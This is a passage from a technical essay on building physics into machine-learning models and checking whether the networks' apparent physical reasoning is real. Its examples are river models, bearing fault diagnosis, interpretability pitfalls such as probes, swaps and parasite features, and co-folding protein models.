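Building physics into a model makes its errors easier to find, which is the best argument for doing it. Because *s*<sub>max</sub> has a name and an expected behaviour, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues could see that a soil store had stopped working. None of the 64 activations of a plain LSTM is supposed to stay constant, so a change in one would not reveal this kind of error.

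Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, evaluated 32 river and land models using a set of 37 physical tests, such as whether a storm on wet ground produces more runoff than the same storm on dry ground. An LSTM for flood forecasting reports only flow, so they could apply just 11 of the tests to it. The other six AI-based models report internal stores, and they could apply an average of about 20 tests to each. Across all the models, they could not score 49 per cent of the possible tests, mostly because a model did not report the necessary quantities.

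These tests also show that a model can conserve mass and still fail in other ways. At each of five training stages, a mass-conserving network's water balance was accurate to within 0.001 per cent of the rainfall, yet the network failed between two and six other tests. In one case, a 60-millimetre storm produced 2.3 millimetres less runoff on wet ground than on dry. A hybrid version of HBV passed its conservation tests, but adding rain reduced its later flow. Most tests use an invented catchment and invented weather, so some failures may come from unfamiliar conditions. The water storage a model reports can also be misleading. To check their tests, Li, Li and colleagues wrote a deliberately broken model that sets its storage to whatever value makes the water balance add up. It passed the conservation check, and they detected the fault only because the storage went outside the physically possible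 range.

Labelled parts give engineers a place to correct an error once they have found it. For example, they can hold a soil's capacity constant, as Álvarez Chaves and colleagues did when they let only *β* vary from day to day. The model then predicted flow only slightly better than with all its parameters fixed, which suggests that much of the full hybrid's accuracy came from varying the other parameters.

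The loss of accuracy varies. In the British comparison, the standard hybrid scored 0.84 against 0.87 for the plain LSTM, but it did much worse in its worst cases, with a negative NSE in 44 catchments compared with 3 for the LSTM. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect errors in the rainfall or evaporation data for these catchments. An LSTM can learn to compensate for rain that the gauges missed, but a model that conserves mass cannot add the missing water. A later study, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025), found that hybrids and LSTMs performed similarly in most cases, though the hybrids had slightly lower errors in the most extreme floods.

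Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies that used built-in physics to detect faults or predict wear in machines, mostly in batteries and bearings, and found consistent gains in accuracy over conventional methods. They say built-in physics should also improve generalisation, causal inference and interpretability, but conclude that there is not enough evidence for some of these benefits.

The most recent river comparison suggests that physical structure need not reduce accuracy. With help from AI agents, Xia refined a simple bucket model step by step, allowing only changes consistent with conservation and a few other physical principles. The resulting model, CaRT<sup>+</sup>, has 14 internal states and 35 parameters per catchment, and no neural network changes the parameters from day to day. The table compares its median NSE with those of two LSTM designs that use the same inputs.

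| Catchments | CaRT<sup>+</sup> | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 and 0.862 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 and 0.753 |

Xia had not used the Australian catchments while developing the model. In Britain and the United States, averaging three LSTMs still gave slightly better predictions than averaging several copies of CaRT<sup>+</sup>, by 0.003 to 0.012. The parameters of CaRT<sup>+</sup> stay fixed, so a soil capacity cannot rise and fall with the soil's water content as it did in the NonSense hybrid. Two parameters could still compensate for each other, as *a* and *b* do, and hydrologists would need measurements inside the catchment to find out whether this happens.

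## Rotating machinery: physics that supplies a number to check against

Hydrologists need buried sensors to check whether a store labelled "soil moisture" holds the right amount of water. Checking is easier for engineers who diagnose bearings. They can calculate a cracked ring's knock rate before looking at any recording and then look for that rate in a network's explanation, though it is harder to say what a match proves.

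### Why a cracked ring knocks at 107 hertz

Let *d* be the diameter of a ball, *D* the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, *n* the number of balls and *f*<sub>r</sub> the number of turns the shaft makes per second. The inner ring turns with the shaft and touches the balls at a distance (*D* − *d*)/2 from the axis, so its surface moves at π*f*<sub>r</sub>(*D* − *d*). A ball that rolls without slipping has one side moving with the inner ring and the other at rest against the outer ring, so its centre moves at half the inner ring's speed. One trip around the bearing is π*D* long, and each ball therefore makes

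*f*<sub>c</sub> = (*f*<sub>r</sub>/2)(1 − *d*/*D*)

trips per second. A crack in the outer ring meets all *n* balls during each trip, which gives a knock rate of

*f*<sub>outer</sub> = (*n*/2) *f*<sub>r</sub> (1 − *d*/*D*).

A crack in the inner ring turns with the shaft and overtakes the slower balls *f*<sub>r</sub> − *f*<sub>c</sub> times per second, so

*f*<sub>inner</sub> = (*n*/2) *f*<sub>r</sub> (1 + *d*/*D*).

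If the balls press on the rings at an angle *α*, *d*/*D* becomes (*d*/*D*) cos *α* in both formulas. At 1,797 revolutions per minute, a shaft makes 29.95 turns per second. For a bearing with nine balls, *d*/*D* = 0.203 and *α* = 0, the outer-ring rate is then 4.5 × 29.95 × 0.797 = 107.4 hertz and the inner-ring rate is 4.5 × 29.95 × 1.203 = 162.1 hertz. Real balls slip a little, so measured rates differ slightly from the calculated ones.

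| Shaft speed (rpm) | Cracked outer ring | Cracked inner ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1,797 | 107.4 Hz | 162.1 Hz |
| 1,190 | 71.1 Hz | 107.4 Hz |
| 900 | 53.8 Hz | 81.2 Hz |

In this bearing, a cracked outer ring knocks at 3.59 times the shaft speed and a cracked inner ring at 5.41 times. Because these are not whole numbers, engineers can distinguish the knocks from vibrations that repeat once or twice per turn, such as those from an unbalanced rotor. But a knock at 107 hertz indicates a cracked outer ring at 1,797 revolutions per minute and a cracked inner ring at 1,190, so an engineer needs the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry to tell which ring is damaged.

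### Finding 107 hertz in an attribution map

Each knock makes the metal ring at several thousand hertz for a few milliseconds. The pitch of the ringing depends on the machine's structure, and the knock rate determines how often the ringing restarts. Attribution on the raw waveform therefore highlights moments of impact, and an engineer would still have to work out the knock rate from them.

Researchers get around this by computing the signal's spectrum and attaching the inverse calculation to the front of the trained network. They can then compute Shapley values for frequencies instead of moments in time, without changing the network. Decker and colleagues used the spectrum of the envelope, the curve that follows the peaks of the vibration, because it shows the knock rate directly.

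Shapley values are slow to compute for so many inputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, keep only the first and last steps of the calculation. If *b* is a background recording, the score of component *i* is

½[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *i* taken from *b*)] + ½[*f*(*b* with *i* taken from *x*) − *f*(*b*)],

averaged over several backgrounds. They also score neighbouring frequencies in groups. With groups of three, SHEP took about 12 seconds per recording, compared with 61 for a standard approximation of Shapley values, and the two usually gave similar patterns. The shortcut has a price. For a product of three inputs that all equal 1, with a background of 0, each Shapley value is 1/3, but SHEP gives each input 1/2, so the scores add up to 1.5 when the output is 1.

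To check their method, the team simulated two faults, one with 100 knocks per second ringing at 2.5 kilohertz and the other with 125 knocks per second ringing at 3.5 kilohertz. They added a third series of knocks to every recording. SHEP assigned no importance to this shared series, and it attributed the second fault both to the presence of its own knocks and to the absence of the other fault's. This confirms that SHEP finds what distinguishes the classes. But each knock rate came with its own pitch, so a network could separate the faults by pitch alone, and nobody knows whether this one did.

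Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, from the same laboratory, score pitch and knock rate together. They calculate how the strength of each frequency *f* changes over time and then take the spectrum of those changes:

CS(*f*, *α*) = ∫ |STFT(*f*, *t*)|² e<sup>−i2π*αt*</sup> d*t*,

where STFT(*f*, *t*) is the spectrum of a short stretch of signal around time *t*, and *α* is the rate at which the strength rises and falls. A cracked outer ring produces a spot at the pitch of its ringing and *α* = 107 hertz.

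They applied CS-SHAP to a network that distinguished healthy bearings from three kinds of fault in the Case Western data. For a cracked outer ring, it attributed the prediction to ringing near 2.9 and 3.4 kilohertz that rose and fell at the calculated knock rate. Scores for pitch alone were contradictory around 3.3 kilohertz, where inner-ring and ball faults both ring, but CS-SHAP separated the two faults by their knock rates.

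The match at 107 hertz makes it unlikely that the network relied only on a steady hum, which does not rise and fall, but it does not show that the network measured the rate. A network could instead predict a cracked outer ring whenever the ringing near 3.4 kilohertz comes in sharp bursts, whatever their spacing. Replacing the 107-hertz component with one from a healthy recording would smooth out the bursts and change that network's output, so the test would also identify 107 hertz as important. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations because all the recordings came from one shaft speed.

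The healthy class gives more cause for concern. The network recognised it largely by a steady tone at 360 hertz, which the team describes as the shaft speed multiplied by 12, the number of balls. But the two knock rates in any bearing add up to *nf*<sub>r</sub>, and the team's add up to 270 hertz at 30 turns per second, so the bearing has nine balls. The formulas above do not predict a tone at 360 hertz. That frequency is six times that of American mains electricity, so the tone may come from the motor's power supply. The Case Western collection contains only one pair of healthy bearings, as Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) point out in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*. The tone could therefore be a peculiarity of that one assembly, like the test-rig hum in the invented example, except that here it would indicate a healthy bearing.

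### The same bearing in training and test

The network in both attribution studies classified every test recording correctly, but the test was probably too easy. Each class contained 119 segments of 2,000 measurements, or 238,000 in total. A Case Western recording lasts about 10 seconds and holds about 120,000 measurements at this sampling rate, so neighbouring segments seem to overlap by half. If the segments were split at random, much of the test data would also be in the training set.

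Splitting by motor load removes the overlap but leaves a subtler leak. Case Western's engineers cut one fault into each damaged bearing and ran it under several loads, so the same bearing appears in both training and test data. Rosa and colleagues report that when Hendriks's team split the recordings by fault size instead, which separates the damaged bearings, accuracy fell from 95 to 53 per cent. In a similar comparison by Abburi's team, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8 to 69.5 per cent. Even these splits had the only healthy pair of bearings in both training and test data. Rosa and colleagues avoid this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each kind of fault. Recordings of one fault can then serve as negative examples for another, and all the healthy recordings can go into the test set.

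A stricter split usually leaves fewer bearings to train on, which could explain part of the fall. Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by changing only the test recordings, as described earlier for the Case Western data. They did the same with bearings from Paderborn University that had worn out naturally. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, in per cent, for three forms of input.

| Test recordings | Waveform | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
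|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen bearings only | 54 | 61 | 77 |
| With training bearings, new operating condition | 87 | 92 | 88 |
| With training bearings, repeat of a known condition | 99 | 100 | 100 |

For one of the Case Western networks, they also took the 15 activations with the largest weights in the diagnosis of each kind of fault and compared them across recordings. The activations stayed much the same when a training bearing ran under a different load, but were inconsistent for other bearings with the same damage, so the activations seem to identify individual bearings.

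On unseen bearings, this network scored 94.8 per cent for inner-ring faults but 53.9 per cent for outer-ring faults, barely better than guessing. Cracked outer rings at the same end of the Case Western motor all knock at nearly the same rate, whatever the size of the crack, so a network that used this rate should recognise a cracked ring that was not in its training data. The tested network was trained on only one recording of each fault, and a better-trained one might do better. But the attribution studies also used very few bearings, and a spot at 107 hertz on an attribution map does not show that their networks would pass the same test.

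### Filters in the shape of a knock

A second approach builds the physics into the network's first layer. That layer normally slides filters along the signal, and training is free to choose every number in them. In WaveletKernelNet and similar designs, each filter is a wavelet, a short oscillation whose general shape engineers fix in advance. An engineer could, for example, give every filter the form of a single knock,

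*w*(*t*) = e<sup>−*βt*</sup> sin(2π*ft*),

and let training choose only the pitch *f* and the rate of decay *β*. Frequency-aware convolution, another design in the review by Braun and colleagues, ties the filters to frequencies.

The engineer can then read *f* from the trained filter and compare it with the pitch at which the machine rings when someone taps it. This is a physical check on the ringing, not on the knock rate. At 12,000 measurements per second, knocks at 107 hertz come 112 measurements apart. A filter 64 measurements long never covers two of them, so only later layers, which are usually ordinary, can compare their timing. Those layers could identify the bearing from the wavelets' output just as they could from the raw signal.

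Such filters can remove a shortcut. If they all respond to frequencies above 500 hertz, a low hum hardly reaches the rest of the network. Changing the input can have a similar effect. In the Paderborn results above, the envelope spectrum gave the best score on unseen bearings and the smallest advantage for familiar ones. On the Ottawa data, however, Vieira and colleagues found that the ordinary spectrum worked slightly better than the envelope.

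### A network that also predicts the frequency

Attribution maps and filters leave it to an expert to find a number and compare it with theory. The Diagnostic Evidence Network, or DENet, outputs the number itself. It comes from a team led by a different Chen: Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*. An encoder turns a short piece of vibration into a list of activations, and separate output layers, called heads, use them to predict the class of fault, a frequency and the moments at which impacts occur. Training minimises

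*L* = *L*<sub>class</sub> + 0.05 *L*<sub>frequency</sub> + 0.02 *L*<sub>impact</sub>.

The correct output of the frequency head is the theoretical knock rate for a damaged bearing and the shaft frequency for a healthy one.

When DENet diagnoses a fault, an engineer can calculate the theoretical rate for that fault and subtract it from the predicted frequency without knowing the bearing's true condition. On artificially damaged Paderborn bearings at 1,500 revolutions per minute, where the theoretical rates are 76.3 hertz for the outer ring and 123.7 hertz for the inner, the predicted frequency was off by 6.2 hertz on average. The average error was 6.1 hertz on a Jiangnan University data set with three shaft speeds.

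A large deviation is a good sign that the diagnosis is wrong, as the Paderborn results show.

| Deviation from theory | Fault diagnoses | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5–10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10–20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

Chen and colleagues suggest sending diagnoses that deviate by more than 10 hertz to an expert. On these data, the expert would review 1,997 cases and find 216 of the 230 errors.

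The network's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen class, flags wrong diagnoses better than the frequency deviation does. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis is ranked as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. On the Paderborn data it was 0.983 for confidence and 0.970 for the frequency deviation, and on the Jiangnan data it was 0.969 and 0.871. Combining the two measures raised the confidence figures by only 0.001 and 0.002. The strongest evidence for the frequency check comes from diagnoses with confidence above 0.99. On the Paderborn data, 7 of the 905 that deviated by more than 10 hertz were wrong, compared with 7 of the other 15,960. A confidence threshold of 0.99 would let these errors through, but there are very few of them.

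### Measuring the knocks or naming the fault

DENet predicts the fault and the frequency with separate heads that use the same activations. In a concept bottleneck, the diagnosis would instead depend on the predicted frequency. DENet's frequency head could therefore be identifying the fault first and then outputting the frequency associated with it.

Such a head could still catch errors. Suppose it averages the two theoretical rates, weighted by the probabilities of the two faults. If the network is 70 per cent sure of an outer-ring crack and 30 per cent sure of an inner-ring one, the result is 0.7 × 76.3 + 0.3 × 123.7 = 90.5 hertz, which deviates from the theoretical outer-ring rate by 14.2 hertz. If it is 99 per cent sure of an outer-ring crack, the deviation is 0.5 hertz. The deviation would then be the network's confidence converted into hertz, and it would detect errors about as well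 as confidence does, even though the head had not measured the rate of the knocks. DENet's deviation is not an exact copy of its confidence, as the 7 errors among 905 show, but it may be a second measure of the same evidence about the class.

To guard against this, Chen and colleagues stretched or compressed half of the recordings in time during training, by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.25, and scaled the target frequency to match. An outer-ring crack could then have any rate from 61 to 95 hertz, so the fault class alone no longer determined the frequency. But compressing a recording raises the pitch of the ringing along with the knock rate, so the head could still identify the fault, estimate the compression from the pitch, and scale the fault's usual frequency accordingly. That would fail on a real machine, where a faster shaft raises the knock rate but barely changes the pitch of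 the ringing. The team did not stretch or compress the test recordings, so the results do not show how well the predicted frequency follows a change in knock rate.

The strongest evidence that DENet's frequency head does more than look up a frequency for each fault class comes from the Jiangnan data. The best possible guess from the class alone has an average error of 9.4 hertz, and DENet's error was 6.1 hertz, so the head must use some information about speed. That information need not come from the knocks. Three speeds and three kinds of fault give only nine right answers, and the head could look them up if it detected the speed from some other trace in the vibration. Recordings at 700 or 900 revolutions per minute, which were not in the training data, would be a better test. The Paderborn data has a single speed, so the fault alone determines the frequency.

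The team also fed the frequency head random numbers in place of the encoder's activations, and its predictions failed. The head therefore needs those activations, but it could be using the information they carry about the class rather than any knock rate. Networks trained without a frequency head classified 98.54 per cent of recordings correctly, compared with 98.68 per cent for the full design. That difference is no larger than the variation between training runs, so accurate diagnosis evidently does not require the frequency output.

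The most serious problem is that the recordings are so short. Each piece of Paderborn data lasts 16 milliseconds, and the knocks of a cracked outer ring come 13.1 milliseconds apart, so only about one piece in five contains the two knocks needed to measure an interval. Yet the average error for outer-ring faults was just 1.3 hertz, compared with 12.4 hertz for inner-ring faults, where nearly every piece covers two knocks. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger error to the varying strength of inner-ring knocks, since the crack moves in and out of the part of the bearing that carries the load. That is reasonable, but timing the knocks cannot explain the small outer-ring error. They write that the head "presumably relies on class-related and speed-related signal morphology", such as how quickly the ringing dies away.

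The errors also fit this account. When DENet classified a bearing with a cracked inner ring as healthy, the predicted frequency usually moved to the shaft frequency, the training target for healthy bearings. Chen and colleagues say that the two heads "err coherently" and that the check cannot expose errors on which the heads agree. The check applies only when DENet diagnoses a fault, so it would have missed all 182 damaged Paderborn recordings that DENet classified as healthy. Chen and colleagues make no causal claim about the deviation. They also split overlapping segments between training and test data, so both heads may have benefited from training on the same bearings.

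These limits are easy to miss in the final product, a maintenance report that a language model writes from DENet's outputs. After fine-tuning, only 2 per cent of the reports contained claims that DENet's outputs did not support, and three specialists rated their technical accuracy at 4.5 out of 5. In one example, the report states that a predicted frequency of 74.63 hertz matches the theoretical 76.32 hertz and supports the diagnosis of an outer-ring fault. The two frequencies do match closely, and the explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it faithfully describes how DENet reached the diagnosis.

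A direct test would use artificial recordings, each long enough to contain several knocks, in which the knocks move closer together while the pitch and decay of the ringing stay fixed. If the predicted frequency rose to match, the head would be measuring the knock rate. To show that the diagnosis also uses the rate, one would have to intervene on the activations that carry it.

### A claim of "genuine bearing dynamics expertise"

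Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim on weaker evidence in *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*. Their final network is a small transformer that receives ten tokens. One summarises 81 features of the recording, including the strength of the vibration at the calculated knock rates. Eight hold overlapping patches of the waveform, and the last holds the recording's similarity to stored fault patterns, which they call knowledge. The network averaged 98.49 per cent accuracy on four data sets, in tests within each set. They conclude from two analyses of its workings that it encodes "genuine bearing dynamics expertise rather than statistical co-occurrence".

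The first analysis uses gradients to divide the credit for a diagnosis among the three kinds of token. Eight of the ten tokens are patches, so the patches would receive 80 per cent of the credit if every token counted equally. They received slightly less, between 71.5 and 79.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute this share to the sharp impacts of a damaged bearing, but they compare it with a "10% uniform baseline", which is the equal share of a single token. The feature token received 24.7 per cent for outer-ring faults, well over its equal share of 10 per cent. Of the two results, this one is the better candidate for a physical interpretation, because the calculated knock rates enter the model through the features.

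The second analysis concerns attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from its tokens. In the first of six layers, the knowledge token gave each patch a weight of 0.106 to 0.118, which the team interprets as "active knowledge validation" of the signal. These weights are close to the 0.1 that uniform attention over ten tokens would give. The design also removes the knowledge token after training, so its attention weights cannot explain a diagnosis in the field.

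Some of the physics the team built in is also doubtful. An earlier stage gives extra weight to the middle patches when it detects a possible inner-ring fault, on the grounds that the impacts concentrate in the middle of the signal. But a recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so its middle has no physical meaning. Starting the recording a few milliseconds later would move the same impacts to other patches.

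Even attention weights that differed strongly would show only where the network gets its information. To claim that it has expertise in bearing dynamics, researchers would have to name a mechanism, such as comparing the knock rate with the rate calculated from speed and geometry. They would then have to find activations that carry both rates for bearings and speeds outside the training data, and swap them between runs. For example, in a recording of a cracked outer ring at 1,797 revolutions per minute, they would leave the measured rate at 107 hertz and replace the activations that carry the shaft speed with those from a run at 1,190. According to the table of knock rates, 107 hertz at that speed indicates a cracked inner ring, so a network that reasons as a bearing engineer does must report one.

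## Whether a claim of physical reasoning can be verified

Suppose a bearing network passed that swap test by diagnosing a cracked inner ring once its activations encoded the lower shaft speed. This would be good evidence that the network compares the knock rate with the shaft speed, but not proof, because the swap might have changed the diagnosis through a mechanism that the network never uses on real recordings. Every other kind of evidence is also inconclusive, and some methods produce a convincing explanation even for a network that has learned nothing.

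### Reading physics from a random network

A linear probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. The probe may also learn part of the task itself instead of only reading the answer from the network's representations. To measure how well a probe can learn a task on its own, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train the same kind of probe on a control task with random answers, for instance one random label for each distinct word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

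In a hypothetical test, 20 bearings each run at a different fixed speed, so each has a different knock rate. A probe predicts the knock rate in new recordings of these bearings with an *R*² of 0.95. Engineers then assign each bearing a random number and train a second probe to predict that number. If the second probe reaches 0.90, a probe can identify the bearing from the layer and output whatever number is paired with it, so the original 0.95 is poor evidence that the layer encodes knock rate.

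A good control randomises the quantity of interest and leaves everything else unchanged. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an intermediate state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning lets the model recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average lead in the area under the ROC curve of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Researchers could test GraphCast's sea-ice features in a similar way, by shuffling the ice extents between years while keeping the calendar date. A probe that predicted the shuffled values as well as the real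 ones would be detecting the season.

Control tasks can themselves mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe learned random word labels with 74.5 per cent accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The control task rests on the false assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. A layer that records which word it is processing already contains all the information a probe needs to look up that word's label.

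A second safeguard is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this with a language model whose parameters are random. Using the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could predict better than chance whether the sentiment was positive. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond.

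This happens because random layers still pass on information about their input. If a layer has enough nodes, a linear fit to its activations can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, even if the layer's parameters are random. For a network that receives a planet's position, those functions include the star's gravitational pull. A probe's score therefore means little until someone compares it with the score on a copy of the network with random parameters. The paper reports that this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and makes many other effects much smaller. MacMillan and Ouellette used an untrained GraphCast as the same kind of baseline for autoencoder features.

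### Swaps that create impossible states

Interventions can show that an output depends on certain activations, but they may combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose natural values fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, it includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce values outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the activation axes.

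For the mass on a spring, this need not matter, since any *k*/*m* can occur with any displacement. But in a hurricane, gradient wind balance ties the wind to the pressure gradient. If an analyst increases the pressure gradient inside GraphCast without changing the wind, the resulting storm is unlike any in the training data, and the network's response may not show how it handles real storms.

Grant and colleagues tested three common types of intervention, including edits through sparse autoencoders, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W*, adding a vector *v* with *Wv* = 0 changes nothing, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. The shift is harmful when it activates a pathway that is normally inactive, because the output may then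 change as the analyst predicted but for a different reason. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the natural range when fitting the map between activations and quantities. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the shift without making the interventions less accurate.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a swap can badly mislead. The argument also applies to the bearing network. Suppose the network has an activation *d* that is 3 if the recording contains a knock and −3 if not, but no later step uses *d*. Another activation, *s*, is 1 if there is a hum and −1 if not, and the network reports a crack whenever *s* is positive. An analyst who believes the network relies on the knock treats the sum *d* + *s* as its "knock quantity". She copies this sum from a donor run and leaves the difference *s* − *d* unchanged.

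| Run | *d* | *s* | *d* + *s* | *s* − *d* | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: healthy bearing, quiet rig | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | healthy |
| Donor: cracked bearing, quiet factory machine | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | healthy |
| Original after the swap | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | crack |

The network does not use knocks, but swapping one in still changes the diagnosis to "crack", as the analyst expected. This happens because, in the coordinates she chose, swapping the unused activation also changes the one the network uses. She can detect the error from two signs: the network classified the donor recording as healthy despite its knock, and *s* never reaches 2 in ordinary use. She would miss the first sign if all her recordings came from the original test rigs, where every knock comes with a hum.

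Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They also found parasite features in real models. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, perhaps by computing whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry value for 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work could not find a carry variable by rotating the activations. When the team also allowed a linear transformation of just two rotated coordinates, these replacements worked well.

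They then mapped the plane of those two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other, which is the pattern of a parasite. Removing the whole plane left the model's accuracy at 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.1 per cent after removing random planes, so the model can evidently add almost as well without it.

Even removal tests can mislead, because other parts of a network can compensate for what was removed. A network that diagnoses bearings might be able to detect cracks from either a knock or a hum. Removing just one would leave the diagnosis unchanged, so an analyst who tested them one at a time could conclude that the network uses neither. She would have to remove both together, and with ten possible signals there are 1,023 combinations to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem overdetermination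 and describes it as the main weakness of causal methods.

### Tests that change the physics

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by testing only behaviour. They change the input in a way for which physics dictates the result. A spring with a stiffness of 9 newtons per metre and a mass of 1 kilogram, displaced by 0.5 metres, accelerates at −4.5 metres per second squared. A model of it should also pass these tests:

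| Test | Change | Required acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | displacement of −0.5 instead of 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Units | mass in grams (1,000) and stiffness in grams per second squared (9,000) | −4.5 |
| Limiting case | stiffness of 0 | 0 |

Passing the test is evidence that a model's predictions are physically consistent, but a model can achieve this without the right internal steps. A failure proves that the model breaks the law in that condition, but not that it never uses the law. A network might divide *k* by *m* correctly up to 100 and incorrectly at 9,000. Scaling both numbers by 2 instead of 1,000 would test the same property within the range of the training data.

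A more demanding test alters the system so that the usual outcome becomes physically impossible. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) applies this test to models that predict the shape of a protein and the position of a small molecule, or ligand, bound to it. These models are very accurate in ordinary use. On one benchmark, AlphaFold3, without information about the binding site, placed about 81 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method.

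Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail, which positively charged amino acids hold in place. They made three altered versions of the protein, each with different replacements for all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. They ran four models on each version: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

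| Binding site | Where the models put ATP | Probability of binding in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | correct site in all four | 0.61 |
| Emptied: all 11 replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | same site and similar position in all four | 0.42 |
| Filled: all 11 replaced by bulky phenylalanine | entirely inside the site in two, still drawn towards it in the others | 0.00 |
| Reversed: each replaced by an amino acid of dissimilar size and polarity | original site in all four | 0.00 |

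The filled and reversed sites are convincing evidence. Several of the predictions for them had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The emptied site is weaker evidence because the simulation still gave ATP a substantial chance of binding there. The models also have to place the ligand somewhere, so a correct prediction would have put it elsewhere on the surface, ideally with low confidence.

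The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, a protein absent from that data. Three of the four models placed its ligand correctly and kept it in nearly the same position after every alteration. The team then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs with altered binding sites. For the unaltered proteins, 78 per cent of predictions with a confidence score above 80 were correct. With altered sites, AlphaFold3 still put the ligand in the original position in 42 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the alteration. The predicted position therefore changed for some proteins, but stayed the same for more than half of those AlphaFold3 had first predicted correctly.

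Altering the ligand gave mixed results. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative tail with up to three positively charged groups, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the site, while the other two models hardly moved it. In another enzyme, they attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time to block its hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first, which they count as the expected response. But their own simulation gave a binding probability of 0.81 with one methyl group and 0.06 with two, so Chai-1 seems to have moved the sugar too early.

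A plausible cause of the failures is that most of these models also receive the sequences and structures of related proteins from a database. Changing 11 amino acids will probably not change which relatives the search returns, so much of the input stays the same. A model that places ATP where this protein family usually holds it would be right until the binding site is destroyed. A later benchmark, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, is consistent with this explanation, since it found that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a test case is to the training data.

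Masters and colleagues refuted a physical claim with a test that did not examine the models' activations. Even if the models had passed, the test could not have shown that they calculate electrical attraction between atoms.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different one may pass as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this on networks small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one. One network, with two hidden layers of three nodes, had learned "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs *A* and *B* is true. There are several ways to compute it, including

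(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*), or (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*).

The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85, and each had an average of 536 labelings of its nodes with logical operations that fitted the activations, giving about 45,500 explanations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for activations that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when swapped. Both algorithms matched perfectly, through a total of 159 different mappings. In networks with five nodes per layer, the median number of explanations reached 910,000 by the first method and 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

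These results depend partly on counting the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, as Méloux and colleagues do, although an engineer might not care where a calculation happens. Their task also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, and every intermediate value is either true or false. An explanation tested by swapping *k*/*m* between thousands of springs must predict thousands of different numerical outputs, so far fewer wrong explanations should pass. But using a larger network does not solve the problem by itself. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

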